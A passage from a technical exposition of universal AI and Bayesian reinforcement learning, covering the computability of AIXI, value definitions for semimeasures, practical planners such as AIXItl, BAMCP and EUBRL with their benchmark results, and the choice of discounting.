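- Δ2 contains the *limit computable* questions. For these, a program can keep giving answers that eventually settle on the right one, without ever knowing that they have settled.

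Whether p stops is limit computable. A program that runs p can answer "no" at first and change to "yes" if p stops. It changes its answer at most once, but someone who reads a "no" can't know whether it is final. A quantity such as a probability is limit computable if a program's estimates converge to it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, a 2025 paper on learning in games, describes this as approximation to "arbitrary but unknown precision".

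Δ2 is the highest level that an ordinary program can approach. Higher levels require an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions such as whether a program stops. Leike and Hutter therefore argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable (in Δ2), since otherwise it can't guide practical work.

### Why no program computes AIXI

In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved by contradiction that AIXI is not computable, whatever programming language defines its weights.

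Suppose some program computes AIXI's policy π. Then one can write an environment μ that runs this program as a subroutine and compares each of the agent's actions with the one π prescribes. The reward is 0 until an action differs, and 1 forever from then on. Since μ is itself a program, AIXI's mixture includes it with some positive weight w.

When AIXI acts in μ, it follows π and so never receives any reward. Hutter proved that a Bayesian mixture agent learns to predict the value of the policy it follows. The value that AIXI expects from π therefore approaches 0 and is eventually less than w.

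But deviating from π is always worth at least w. μ has predicted every percept with certainty, so each application of Bayes' rule multiplies its weight by 1 and divides it by a number no greater than 1, which means the weight never falls below w. In μ, an agent that deviates gets a reward of 1 at every later step, so deviating has a normalized value of 1. In the other candidates its value is at least 0, so the weighted average over all candidates is at least w.

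So the value of π is less than w, while the value of deviating is at least w. This contradicts the fact that π is the policy with the highest value under the mixture, so no program can compute π.

It makes no difference how small w is. If μ is 1,000 bits long, w is about 10^(−301), but the value AIXI expects from its own policy eventually falls below that too.

The theorem covers agents with a finite lifetime as well as agents that discount. For any fixed lifetime m, AIXI's policy fits in a finite table, because only finitely many policies differ during the first m steps. Some program therefore prints that table, even though nobody can tell which program it is. So for finite lifetimes, the theorem means that no single program can take m as input and return the right policy for every m.

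An environment like μ also exists for small mixtures. In the lever example, it would be a lever that gives a reward only when the Bayes-optimal agent doesn't pull it. That lever isn't one of the two candidates, so there is no contradiction, and the agent is still computable. AIXI's mixture, however, contains every computable environment, so it would include any computable environment designed to work against AIXI.

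This also limits what AIXI can learn about other agents like itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing another AIXI agent may not be on the list, in which case nothing guarantees that AIXI's predictions converge to the truth. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, favour a variant called reflective AIXI. Its candidate environments can query an oracle that answers questions about programs that use the same oracle. This puts the agent at the same level of the hierarchy as the environments on its list, and at least one such oracle is limit computable.

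### Exact ties between actions

AIXI could still be limit computable. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly the same value.

Suppose a computer chooses between two actions by comparing estimates that converge to their true values. If the true values differ, the estimates eventually stay in the right order and the choice settles. If both values are 0.5, the estimates for one action might run 0.51, 0.499, 0.5001, 0.49999 and so on, while those for the other stay at 0.5. The computer then keeps switching forever, even though the actions are equally good. A rule such as "take the first action in a tie" doesn't help, because the estimates can never confirm that there is a tie. With such a rule, limit computable values guarantee only a policy in Δ3, one level higher than the values themselves.

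Leike and Hutter constructed an environment in which ties really do cause this much trouble. It is a mixture of candidates numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and it shows the agent a number n that stands for a program. The agent then chooses between two actions:

- Action β yields a reward of 1 forever.
- Action α yields the same in candidate i if program n stops on input i. Otherwise the environment gets stuck and no further reward arrives.

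If program n stops on every input, the two actions have equal value, and an agent that breaks ties in favour of α chooses α. If the program does not stop on at least one input, α is worth slightly less and the agent chooses β. The agent's choice therefore shows whether program n stops on every input. That is a Π2 question, and no limit computable policy can answer it for every n.

However, this result applies to an agent that knows it is in this particular environment. It doesn't show that AIXI's own mixture produces enough ties to cause the same problem. Leike and Hutter state in the abstracts of both papers that AIXI isn't limit computable, but they prove this only for one definition of value, which they advise against, and only for some programming languages. For the definition they recommend, they prove that AIXI is in Δ3 and that, for some languages, it is at least as hard as the halting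 problem. A limit computable agent could meet both conditions. Wyeth and Hutter are more careful and write only that AIXI "may be as hard as" Δ3.

### Settling for almost the best action

An ε-optimal agent doesn't need to detect ties. The computer can keep its current choice until another action's estimate is ahead by more than some margin, such as 0.01. If two actions are tied, their estimates eventually stay within 0.01 of each other and the choice stops changing. If another action is better by more than 0.01, the computer eventually switches. Its final choice is therefore at most 0.01 worse than the best action. Losses add up over successive steps, so the margin has to shrink. If it starts at ε/2 and halves at every step, the total loss is at most ε.

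Leike and Hutter use a different construction, which rounds the values to a grid, and prove that an ε-optimal AIXI is limit computable. They also show that ε can shrink towards 0 over time at any computable rate, so the agent's value can get arbitrarily close to the optimum.

But the agent is still not computable in general. For any given history, the program outputs an action, may change it many times, and eventually stops changing it once it is good enough, although nobody can tell from the output when that has happened.

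Leike and Hutter showed that this limitation can be real by designing a programming language whose mixture gives a weight of 1/2 to one special environment and 1/8 to the usual mixture. The special environment behaves like the usual mixture until it shows the agent a number n. One action then yields a reward of 1/2 forever. The other yields a reward of 1 forever if program n stops, and otherwise the environment gets stuck. In either case, the special environment puts the right action ahead by at least 1/4, and the rest of the mixture can reduce that lead by at most 1/8, leaving it at least 1/8 ahead. An agent within 1/9 of the optimum must therefore choose correctly, so its actions solve the halting problem.

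If the agent knows its environment and that environment is a computable measure, exact and ε-optimal planning are each one level lower in the arithmetical hierarchy. An exactly optimal AIμ is limit computable, and only ties between actions keep it from being computable. An ε-optimal AIμ is computable, because a program can drop the terms beyond the effective horizon and calculate the others as precisely as it needs to.

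### Rewards in histories that end

The limit computable version of AIXI also depends on how one defines value when a history may end. Hutter's original definition for an unlimited future takes the expectimax formula for lifetime m and lets m grow without bound. This is the *iterative* value function. For a policy in environment ν, and leaving out the division by Γ_1, it is

lim_{m→∞} Σ_{e_1…e_m} (γ_1 r_1 + … + γ_m r_m) · ν(e_1 … e_m | a_1 … a_m)

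The formula multiplies all the rewards up to step m by the probability that the history lasts until step m. If the history ends earlier, none of its rewards count, even those the agent has already received.

The *recursive* value function instead multiplies each reward by the probability of getting as far as that reward:

Σ_k Σ_{e_1…e_k} γ_k r_k · ν(e_1 … e_k | a_1 … a_k)

The recursive value function gets its name because the value at any step is the expected reward on that step plus the expected value of what follows. It agrees with the iterative value function if histories never end, so the choice between them doesn't affect AIμ. The choice does affect AIXI, because ξ is a semimeasure and can assign positive probability to histories ending.

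Leike and Hutter illustrate the difference with a choice between two actions. The first yields a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The second yields a small reward ε, after which the environment continues forever with rewards of 0. To maximize reward, an agent should take the first action, and under the recursive definition it does, because 1 is more than ε. Under the iterative definition, the first action is worth 0 because its history doesn't reach step 2, so the agent takes the second. In effect, it plans as if it were certain to survive. With ε = 0.001, it gives up 99.9 per cent of the available reward.

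The iterative definition is also harder to compute. With the recursive definition, looking further ahead can only add to the total, since rewards are never negative. A computer can therefore approach the total from below, and dividing it by the probability of the history so far gives a limit computable value. With the iterative definition, looking further ahead can also remove rewards already in the total, because more histories turn out to end. A reward counts only if its history goes on forever, and whether it does is a Π2 question, like whether a program prints percepts forever.

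For this reason, accepting an ε-optimal policy isn't enough to make an iterative, discounting AIXI limit computable. Leike and Hutter again use a choice between a safe reward of 1/2 per step and a conditional reward of 1 per step. This time the conditional reward continues only as long as program n stops on each successive input. Its iterative value is 1 if the program stops on every input, but 0 if the program fails to stop on, say, the millionth, despite the earlier rewards. For some programming languages, even an agent within 1/9 of the optimum has to tell these cases apart.

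### What a longer horizon costs

The 2015 paper compares a finite lifetime, which the designer can set to any m, with discounting over an unlimited future. These are the lowest levels at which Leike and Hutter could place each agent:

| Agent | Optimal, finite lifetime | Optimal, discounted | ε-optimal, finite lifetime | ε-optimal, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI, iterative value | Δ3 | Δ4 | Δ2 | Δ3 |
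| AIXI, recursive value | Δ3 | Δ3 | Δ2 | Δ2 |
| AIμ | Δ2 | Δ2 | Δ1 | Δ1 |

Extending AIXI's lifetime from finite to infinite raises the problem one level in the arithmetical hierarchy with the iterative value function, but not with the recursive one. AIXI is incomputable even with a short lifetime, because its first prediction already needs probabilities from ξ. By contrast, planning in a known POMDP is solvable with a finite horizon and becomes undecidable only when the horizon is infinite.

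The hierarchy doesn't measure running time, so a longer horizon can make any actual approximation much slower without changing its level. The results for discounting require that the weights γ_t have a finite sum and that a computer can approximate them from below. They don't apply to an immortal agent, which gives every future reward the same weight.

Leike and Hutter's later paper, published in a journal in 2018, uses the recursive value function throughout and treats the iterative one separately. It also fixes an error Daniel Filan found in the definition of environments and one Manlio Valenti found in the proof that places the iterative value function in Π2. The levels in the table didn't change.

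The exact definition of an environment matters for AIXI. In the 2018 version, each candidate environment assigns a probability to a whole sequence of percepts, and that probability is lower semicomputable, meaning that a computer can approach it from below. Leike and Hutter note that if only the candidates' probabilities for the next percept had this property, the mixture of all candidates would no longer have it.

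### Missing probability as ignorance

So far, we have treated missing probability as the chance that the environment ends, which many authors equate with the agent's death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it could equally represent ignorance. A stuck program makes no further predictions, but the world may well go on. Under this reading, the semimeasure stands for a set of probability distributions, one for each way of assigning the missing probability to possible continuations.

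To choose an action, the agent must reduce this set to a single value. Wyeth and Hutter use the *Choquet integral*, which here is the expected reward under the least favourable distribution in the set. If rewards can't be negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 at every step. This adds nothing to the rewards already received, so the integral equals the recursive value. The recursive definition therefore makes sense even if one doesn't believe that the environment might end.

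The two readings can disagree when 0 is not a possible reward. In an example from the paper, the agent can choose action 1 for a reward of 1 or action 2 for a reward of 2, but action 2 has a probability of 1/2 of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The discount weight at step t is 2^(−t). The three definitions give these values:

| Policy | Iterative | Recursive | Worst case under ignorance |
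|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

The last value is so high because even the worst continuation gives the lowest possible reward, 1, at every step. An agent prefers the safe policy if it treats the missing probability as the chance that the interaction ends, and the risky policy if it treats that probability as ignorance about what happens next.

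Wyeth and Hutter also extend AIXI to goals other than a sum of rewards. The agent can maximise any continuous utility function on complete histories. Continuity roughly means that events make less and less difference the further in the future they are. They prove that a best policy exists for any such function. If a computer can also approach the utility from below, it can approach the worst-case value of the best policy from below too. This property is stronger than limit computability, which is all that Leike and Hutter had established for the recursive value.

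This property doesn't directly give a better approximation of AIXI, though. To choose between two actions, a computer has to compare two totals that may both still rise, so their order can still change. The property is more useful for proving that AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing time, converges to AIXI.

The result also depends on rewards not being negative. If every reward is −1 or 0, an ending prevents further losses, whereas the worst case under ignorance is a loss at every later step. Under the first reading, where the environment ends, a computer can in general no longer approach the value from below. Adding the same constant to every reward can also change AIXI's best policy, because in a semimeasure the constant is added more times in histories that last longer. In a measure, it is added equally often in every history, so the order of the policies stays the same.

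Wyeth and Hutter leave open which reading is right. They know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, but they acknowledge that ignorance alone is no reason to assume the worst.

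## Approximations and what each gives up

Exact expectimax is intractable for all but the smallest problems, so every agent that runs on a real computer has to approximate it. Its designer can limit the programs it considers, the environments it treats as possible, or the number of futures it examines. The designer can also make it plan as if it would learn nothing more. More computing time makes up for some of the resulting losses but not others.

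### Considering only short, fast programs

Hutter's proposal, AIXItl, searches through policies instead of futures. The designer picks a maximum program length of l bits and a maximum computing time t per step. AIXItl considers only policies that some program can carry out within both limits.

AIXItl compares programs by their own estimates of the reward they will still collect under AIXI's mixture, since nobody can compute a policy's exact value under that mixture. Each program outputs its estimate along with its action. A program could output an estimate that is far too high, so before the first step, AIXItl searches all proofs up to a chosen length in a formal system of logic. It keeps a program only if one of these proofs shows that the program's estimates never exceed the true value.

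At every step, AIXItl runs all the remaining programs on the history and takes the action output by the program with the highest estimate. There are about 2^l programs of up to l bits, and each may run for t operations, so a step takes about t × 2^l operations. For 50-bit programs that may each run for a million operations, a step takes about 10^21 operations, or 19 minutes on a computer that performs 10^18 operations a second. With 60-bit programs, it takes 13 days.

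Hutter proved that, after every history, AIXItl's estimate is at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. The theorem compares proven estimates, not actual rewards. If rewards can't be negative, a program that plays superbly but always prints 0 as its estimate passes the test, because 0 is never too high, but AIXItl has no reason to choose it. The theorem doesn't cover programs without a short enough proof, however well they play. It also doesn't establish how close AIXItl comes to AIXI for a given l and t.

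The lifetime m doesn't appear in the operation count because AIXItl never expands the tree of futures. Instead, the programs must estimate the reward up to step m within time t.

### Considering only environments with a short memory

In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, an early agent modeled on AIXI that could run on an ordinary computer. It keeps the mixture but limits it to environments where the next percept depends only on the recent past.

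The agent encodes actions and percepts as bits and predicts one bit at a time. Each candidate model is a *context tree*, which specifies how many of the latest bits matter for the next prediction. One tree might use only the last bit if it was a 1, but the last three bits if it was a 0. There are 26 trees of depth at most 3 and 458,330 of depth at most 5, and each extra level roughly squares the number. The agent gives smaller trees more weight, as AIXI does with shorter programs.

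*Context tree weighting*, an algorithm from data compression, computes the exact mixture over all these trees without listing them. At each node, it averages a prediction that ignores older bits with one that uses them. A new bit affects only the nodes along one path, so an update changes D + 1 nodes for trees of depth D. To plan, the agent simulates futures by drawing percepts from the mixture. It updates the mixture along each simulated history and undoes the updates afterwards.

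Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small mazes, tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker game, rock-paper-scissors and a version of Pac-Man with limited vision. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent repeats rock whenever it has just won with rock, and otherwise chooses at random. When the opponent chooses at random, the best move is scissors. Scissors wins as often as it loses, but each loss is to rock, so the player knows that rock is coming next and wins with paper. This strategy averages 0.25 per round, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. A player who looks only one round ahead has no reason to prefer scissors, and averages 0.10 if it picks at random whenever the opponent does.

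The agent came close to the best possible score in most of the small problems, but not in Pac-Man. Its fixed tree depth limits how much history it can use. If each step takes up 16 bits, a tree of depth 96 covers only the last six steps, and more data or computing time would not let the agent use anything earlier.

### Sampling the possible futures

*Sparse sampling*, which Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng published in 1999, limits the number of outcomes a planner examines after each action. As Asmuth and Littman describe it, the planner tries each of A actions C times at every node of the tree, drawing the next state from a simulator each time. It continues to depth d, gives the leaves a value of 0 and calculates the other values backwards to the root, as in dynamic programming. The tree has about (AC)^d nodes.

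This number doesn't depend on how many states there are, which makes the method attractive for a Bayes-adaptive MDP, where there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Suppose each of two actions can lead to a million different states. A full tree for three steps has 8 × 10^18 branches, while sparse sampling with C = 10 needs only 8,000. The advantage disappears when each action has few possible outcomes. The lever example has about 10^12 histories over 20 steps, but sparse sampling with C = 10 would build a tree of 10^26 nodes.

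The depth is still in the exponent. For the effective horizon of 459 steps from earlier, the same settings would give about 10^597 nodes.

Asmuth and Littman's planner, BFS3, is designed to avoid building most of this tree. It keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each node. Each simulation follows the action with the highest upper bound and moves to the next state whose value is most uncertain. With enough simulations, BFS3 chooses the same action as sparse sampling. In the worst case, it may still have to try all A^d sequences of actions, as with a combination lock that only one sequence opens.

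BFS3 made better decisions with more computing time in Wumpus World, a 4 × 4 maze where the agent has to infer the positions of pits and a monster from breezes and smells. It earned an average of 0.267 with 500 simulations per step, 0.358 with 1,000, and 0.499 with 5,000.

### Drawing one world per simulation

Planning with a belief state seems to require applying Bayes' rule at every node of the tree, since the agent's belief changes with each simulated percept. That is fast for counts but slow for complicated beliefs. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, presented a planner that avoids it, called BAMCP. To choose an action, BAMCP works as follows:

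1. Draw one MDP at random from the agent's current belief.
2. Simulate a future in that MDP, starting from the agent's current state. At each point, take the action with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / N_a). Q is the action's average result so far, N counts the earlier simulations that reached this point, N_a counts those that took this action there, and c is a constant.
3. On reaching a point that no earlier simulation has reached, add it to the tree. Finish the simulation with a simple default policy, up to the depth where discounting makes further reward negligible.
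4. Use the discounted reward that followed each action in the tree to update that action's average.
5. Discard the MDP and start again from step 1. When time runs out, take the action with the highest average at the root.

The square root in step 2 is large for actions that few simulations have tried, so the search keeps checking them while using most of its simulations on the promising ones.

BAMCP never updates the belief during a simulation, but its averages come out as if it had. In the lever example, suppose that 1,000 simulations pull the lever first. About 500 run in ν1, where the lever pays in 450, and about 500 run in ν2, where it pays in 50. Of the 500 simulations with a payout, 90 per cent run in ν1, because payouts are more likely there. If all 500 pull again, the lever pays in 450 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.1 = 410 of them, or 82 per cent. Bayes' rule gave the same values, 0.9 and 0.82.

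Guez and colleagues proved that this holds for every history. Their proof requires the simulated agent to choose actions based only on the simulated history, not on the MDP that generated it. If the agent could see which MDP it was in, it would act like AIμ, and the average would be 1.45 instead of 1.185.

BAMCP also samples only the parts of an MDP that a simulation uses. If the transition probabilities for different states are independent, it can leave out every state the simulation never visits. This made planning 35 times faster in a maze with 264 states. It also made planning possible on an infinite grid, where a complete MDP would have infinitely many parameters. Each row and column of this grid has its own unknown number between 0 and 1, and the probability that a cell contains a reward is the product of its row's and column's numbers. One observation therefore changes the agent's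 belief about many other cells. BAMCP collected more reward on this grid with more planning time, and less when Guez and colleagues swapped the prior's settings for rows and columns.

With unlimited simulations, BAMCP's values converge to the Bayes-optimal ones, apart from a small error due to the depth limit. Guez and colleagues could offer no useful guarantee for a fixed number of simulations. The underlying search method can miss the best policy for a long time when that policy lies in a part of the tree where most rewards are low. BAMCP also needs many simulations to choose between options of nearly equal value, such as a certain payment of 0.5 and a lever with a Gittins index of 0.5044, which is slightly better at a discount factor of 0.95.

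### Committing to a policy for several steps

A planner can also search deeper by branching less often. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling*, Grover, Basu and Dimitrakakis (2020) let the tree branch only once every K steps. At each branching point, their planner draws N MDPs from the belief at that point and solves each as if it were the true world. It then runs each of the N resulting policies M times, for K simulated steps per run, before branching again.

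For a horizon of T steps, this takes on the order of (NM)^(T/K) calls to the simulator, compared with (AM)^T for sparse sampling. With two actions, N = M = 4, T = 20 and K = 10, that is 256 calls instead of about 10^18. But the plan can't react to new information between branching points. In the maze, the best settings Grover and colleagues found used a single block of at least 100 steps. The planner's plans therefore never included switching policies in response to information it might gain within the block, although it replanned after every real step.

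They also proved a bound on the loss compared with the Bayes-optimal policy, but it is weak. One of its terms is 2(KC + γ^K)/(1 − γ), where C depends on how the agent's belief is spread over dissimilar MDPs. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the loss can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), and the bound is uninformative unless KC + γ^K is below 1/2. With a discount factor of 0.95, this requires K to be at least 14.

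### Two sets of test scores

Guez et al. and Grover et al. both tested planners on a 10 × 10 grid and the 264-state maze. In the grid, only the corner cell opposite the start gives a reward, and a run lasts 2,000 steps. In the maze, the agent collects up to three flags and receives a reward for them at the goal, and a run lasts 20,000 steps. The table gives average total rewards. SBOSS draws several MDPs from the belief and combines them optimistically, and BEB adds a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried.

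| Planner | Grid, Guez and colleagues | Grid, Grover and colleagues | Maze, Guez and colleagues | Maze, Grover and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMCP | 32.7 | 37.1 | 965 | 738 |
| BFS3 | 10.4 | 8.6 | 241 | 225 |
| SBOSS | 21.8 | 13.3 | 671 | 513 |
| BEB | 10 | not tested | 185 | not tested |
| Branching every K steps | not tested | 50.9 | not tested | 945 |

BAMCP clearly beats BFS3 in both studies. Guez and colleagues attribute its advantage in the maze to delayed rewards. BFS3's upper bounds stay too high until it has expanded the tree to the first reward, even if one simulation reaches the goal. In BAMCP, a single successful simulation immediately raises the averages along its path, which leads more simulations to follow it.

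It is less clear whether branching every K steps beats BAMCP. It does on the grid, but its score of 945 in the maze is above BAMCP's score in one study and below it in the other. Grover and colleagues used the original BAMCP code and simulators, so the difference between BAMCP's two scores may come from how each study chose the settings. Grover and colleagues chose each planner's settings in ten trial runs, then measured its performance in 100 further runs. Guez and colleagues reported results for the best settings within a time limit.

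In the tests by Guez and colleagues, the planners maximised discounted reward with a factor of 0.95, which gives an effective horizon of 90 steps at ε = 0.01, but their scores add up all rewards equally over thousands of steps. A planner can therefore get closer to maximising discounted reward without scoring higher. This may be one reason BAMCP's performance fell when Grover and colleagues raised the number of simulations from 10^5 to 10^6.

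### Planning with a frozen belief

Planning takes much less computation if the agent ignores all future learning. The agent replaces each unknown probability with its average under the current belief and solves the resulting *mean MDP* by dynamic programming. The table needs only one entry for each combination of visible state and number of steps remaining. After the next real percept, the agent updates its belief and solves a new mean MDP.

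Planning in the mean MDP removes the reason to explore. In the lever example, the mean MDP has a lever that gives a reward with probability 0.5 on every pull, so the agent takes the certain reward of 0.55 instead. It learns nothing from this choice, so it repeats it at every later step.

Designers therefore add a bonus for uncertainty. Asmuth and Littman describe BEB, in which the planner adds β/(1 + n) to the reward for an action, where n is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state. If this rule applies to both actions in the lever example, both start with a bonus of β, and the agent takes the certain payment. The bonus for that action then falls to β/2, and the agent pulls the lever next if β is above 0.1. If β is below 0.05, it never pulls the lever.

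The right value of β depends on the task and on the remaining lifetime, which determines whether the lever is worth pulling but doesn't appear in the formula for the bonus. Guez and colleagues found that BEB needed a different β to do its best in each of their test problems, and that it couldn't make use of extra planning time. With a tuned β, it scored 386 to BAMCP's 387.6 in a simple problem with nine states, but it came last of the four planners they ran in the maze. But in Wumpus World, a tuned bonus based on the variance of the agent's beliefs earned 0.508, slightly more than BFS3's best result.

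Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, keep the frozen belief but change how the bonus enters. An added bonus leaves the estimated reward at full strength even when that estimate rests on almost no data. EUBRL instead uses

(1 − P) × estimated reward + P × uncertainty

where P is the current uncertainty about an action divided by its maximum. Suppose the maximum is 1, the current uncertainty is 0.8, and the agent overestimates a reward by 0.3. With an added bonus, the planner's reward is too high by the full 0.3. In EUBRL the error shrinks to 0.06. As the agent gathers data, P falls towards 0 and the estimated reward takes over.

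Ma and Lee tested EUBRL on problems where rewards are rare or far away. The first two columns of results come from 500 runs of 1,000 steps each. Chain has five states and unreliable actions, and Loop has two deterministic loops that share a starting state.

| Method | Chain | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| EUBRL | 3,473 | 395 |
| BEB | 3,430 | 386 |
| Sampling one MDP and following its best policy | 3,158 | 377 |
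| Mean MDP without a bonus | 3,078 | 233 |

The low scores in the last row show how poorly an agent with a frozen belief performs without a bonus. EUBRL's lead over other bonus methods is small. The variance-based bonus scored 3,465 on Chain, which is within the margin of error of EUBRL's score. EUBRL's advantage grew on larger problems, including DeepSea, a grid where the agent must keep moving right, with a small penalty for each move, to reach the only large reward. With a prior that encouraged exploration, EUBRL solved a noisy version of DeepSea in every run. The Chain and Loop comparisons don't include BAMCP, so they don't show whether a good bonus can replace planning for future learning.

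EUBRL can also fail permanently. Ma and Lee construct a choice between two levers in which the prior is wrong and very confident. Because its uncertainty is low, the agent gets almost no bonus and is likely to keep pulling the worse lever forever. A Bayes-optimal agent with such a prior can get stuck too.

### What near-Bayes-optimal guarantees promise

BFS3 and BEB have both been proved *near Bayes-optimal*, the weaker standard described earlier that allows a polynomial number of bad steps. The proof for BEB assumes known rewards and a Dirichlet prior. Asmuth and Littman's argument for BFS3 shows how the bound on bad steps arises.

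One approximation lets the agent stop recording transitions from a given state and action once it has seen N of them. With S states and A actions, its belief can then change at most N × S × A times. If the planner runs too few simulations, its estimates err on the high side. An overestimate leads the agent to something it can still learn about, which can happen only as often as its belief can change. The number of bad steps therefore grows at most in proportion to N × S × A.

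This number can be large. The 10 × 10 grid has 100 states and four actions, so even if five observations were enough for each state-action pair, the belief could change 2,000 times. The test run lasted only 2,000 steps, so an agent could act badly throughout and still satisfy a guarantee of this kind. This is consistent with BFS3's low scores on the grid and in the maze. BAMCP did much better, although its guarantee applies only in the limit.

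The guarantee also depends on the prior. An older type of guarantee limits how many bad steps an agent takes in any possible MDP, judged against an agent that knows the true MDP. Asmuth and Littman argue that methods with this older guarantee explore too much, because they have to prepare for MDPs that the agent has good reason to consider unlikely. A near-Bayes-optimal agent may skip that exploration, and it then does badly if one of those MDPs is the true one.

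EUBRL's main theorem is closer to the older type. Ma and Lee compare EUBRL with the best policy for the true MDP and bound the number of steps at which its policy is more than ε worse. For small ε, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³), which is close to the lowest that any method can achieve. It grows with the cube of the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), so raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 1,000.

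### Shortening the horizon when the model is inaccurate

A longer planning horizon takes more computing time and can also lead to worse decisions. Nan Jiang and colleagues showed this in 2015 for agents that estimate an MDP from limited data and then plan as if the estimate were correct. Such an agent can earn more long-term reward by planning with a lower discount factor than the one used to evaluate it. The best planning horizon grows as the agent gathers more data.

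Suppose an agent can take a single payment of 12 or start a machine that pays 1 at every step until it breaks. The machine has a 0.1 chance of breaking after each payment. With a discount factor of 0.99, the machine is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9) = 9.2, so the agent should take the 12. But the agent doesn't know the failure rate. It has watched the machine make ten payments without breaking, which happens 35 per cent of the time, and it concludes that the machine never breaks.

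If the agent plans with a discount factor of 0.99, it values the machine at 100 and makes the wrong choice. If it plans with 0.9, it values the machine at 10 and correctly takes the 12. The small error in the failure rate compounds over every step of the plan, and a lower discount factor limits its effect.

Jiang and colleagues compare this effect to overfitting in statistics. With a longer horizon, more policies can look best, so it is more likely that one of them does only because of errors in the data. But with a shorter horizon, the agent ignores real rewards that are distant. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward can be as high as 100 at a discount factor of 0.99, but only 10 at 0.9. If the machine in the example really never broke, the agent with the shorter horizon would give up 88.

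This result is about agents that ignore the uncertainty in their estimates, as planners with a mean MDP do. If we trust its prior, a Bayes-optimal agent can't expect to gain by shortening its horizon, because it already averages over all the failure rates that fit the data. But once a designer approximates the belief or the planning, the horizon becomes another setting to tune.

### Planning until the uncertainty is gone

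Planning is hard because the belief can keep changing. Once the agent has identified the true MDP, it only needs the best policy for that MDP. Arumugam and Singh (2022) use this fact in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*. They define the *information horizon* I as the number of steps after which the agent is certain to know the true MDP, regardless of its policy and observations.

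Their planner first solves every candidate MDP separately. It then runs the backward calculation over states and beliefs for only the first I steps and uses the ready-made solutions for the rest. For a lifetime of H steps, X combinations of state and belief, S states, A actions and n candidates, the work falls from about X·A·S·n·H to

n·S·A·(X·I + S·(H − I))

Planning only to the information horizon, instead of over the whole lifetime, reduces the computation from 10^11 to 10^9 operations when there are a million combinations, ten states, two actions, five candidates, a lifetime of 1,000 steps and an information horizon of 10 steps.

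The definition of the information horizon is very strict. In the lever example, the horizon is infinite because no number of payouts rules out ν2 completely, and because an agent that always takes the certain payment never learns anything. Arumugam and Singh acknowledge that considering a smaller set of policies may make more sense.

Their other remedy is to round each belief to the nearest one on a finite grid that includes complete certainty about each candidate. In the lever example, two payouts bring the weight of ν1 to 0.988, and a grid with a tolerance of 0.02 could round this up to 1. The agent would then plan as if it knew it was in ν1. Rounding makes the table of beliefs smaller and can shorten the information horizon, but too coarse a grid can make the agent certain of the wrong candidate.

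Arumugam and Singh bound the loss in total reward by 4δ(H − 1)H², where δ is the tolerance of the grid and H is the lifetime in steps. To keep this bound fixed, δ must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/H³. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 over 20 steps requires a δ of about 0.00003, which means about 15,000 grid points for two candidates and far more for a longer list. The lever example has only 41 exact beliefs over 20 steps, so rounding would save nothing there. The bound describes the worst case, and a coarser grid may work well in practice.

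### Training a network to plan

All the planners described so far start a new search for each decision or change in belief. Training a neural network on many sample tasks can do part of this work in advance. *VariBASed* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) combines such a network with a short search.

A network reads the history and produces an approximate belief about the current task. A planner then simulates a set of possible futures, called particles, and updates the belief within each one. At every simulated step, it gives more weight to particles that look promising, using a learned estimate of the reward beyond the search depth. It copies the promising particles and drops the others. The network trains on the planner's choices, so later searches start from better guesses.

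This approach gives up both the exact belief and the full search. Its prior is the distribution of training tasks the designer chose, and nothing guarantees good behaviour on other tasks.

De Vries and colleagues tried the method on two small problems, with 30 training runs each. In the first, the agent has several episodes to find an unknown goal in a grid and use what it has learned. Raising the search from one step and 8 particles to four steps and 32 particles clearly improved the results, but because both increased together, the experiment doesn't show which helped. In the second, the agent searches for the optimum of an unknown function. With the search depth kept at one step, going from 8 to 32 particles made performance slightly worse. De Vries and colleagues suspect that the noisier search with few particles led to more varied exploration during training.

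The paper presents the method as more efficient than earlier ones, but the evidence is thin. The only trained baseline, a network that learns to act from its history without a planner, failed to learn either task, and the paper acknowledges that poor tuning may be to blame.

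## Lifetimes, discount functions and changes of plan

A short horizon can protect a planner from errors in its model, but the designer still has to decide how much each future reward should count. Hutter went through the main options in 2003 and worked out most of their effective horizons in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006). Every option leaves the designer something to choose. Some also produce agents that abandon their plans despite learning nothing new.

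With ε = 1/2, the effective horizon has a simple meaning: half of the remaining weight lies within it and half lies beyond it.

### Fixed lifetimes and moving horizons

With a fixed lifetime m, the m − t + 1 steps remaining at age t count equally, so the effective horizon is half that number. An agent with a lifetime of 1,000 steps looks 500 steps ahead at the start and 50 at age 901.

Hutter considers this the correct choice if the lifetime is known. It usually isn't, because people decide how long to run an agent partly by how well it performs. An agent with a fixed lifetime is also indifferent between early and late reward, as long as the total is the same.

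A moving horizon needs no end date. At each step the agent plans for the next h steps and ignores everything after them, much as a chess program searches to a fixed depth. The designer has to pick h instead of m. The window also moves every time the agent acts, so the agent may change its plan and, in the worst case, put off reward forever.

### Geometric discounting as a chance of survival

Geometric discounting gives step t the weight γ^t, for some γ between 0 and 1. The remaining weight at age t is Γ_t = γ^t/(1 − γ), so

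Γ_{t+k}/Γ_t = γ^k

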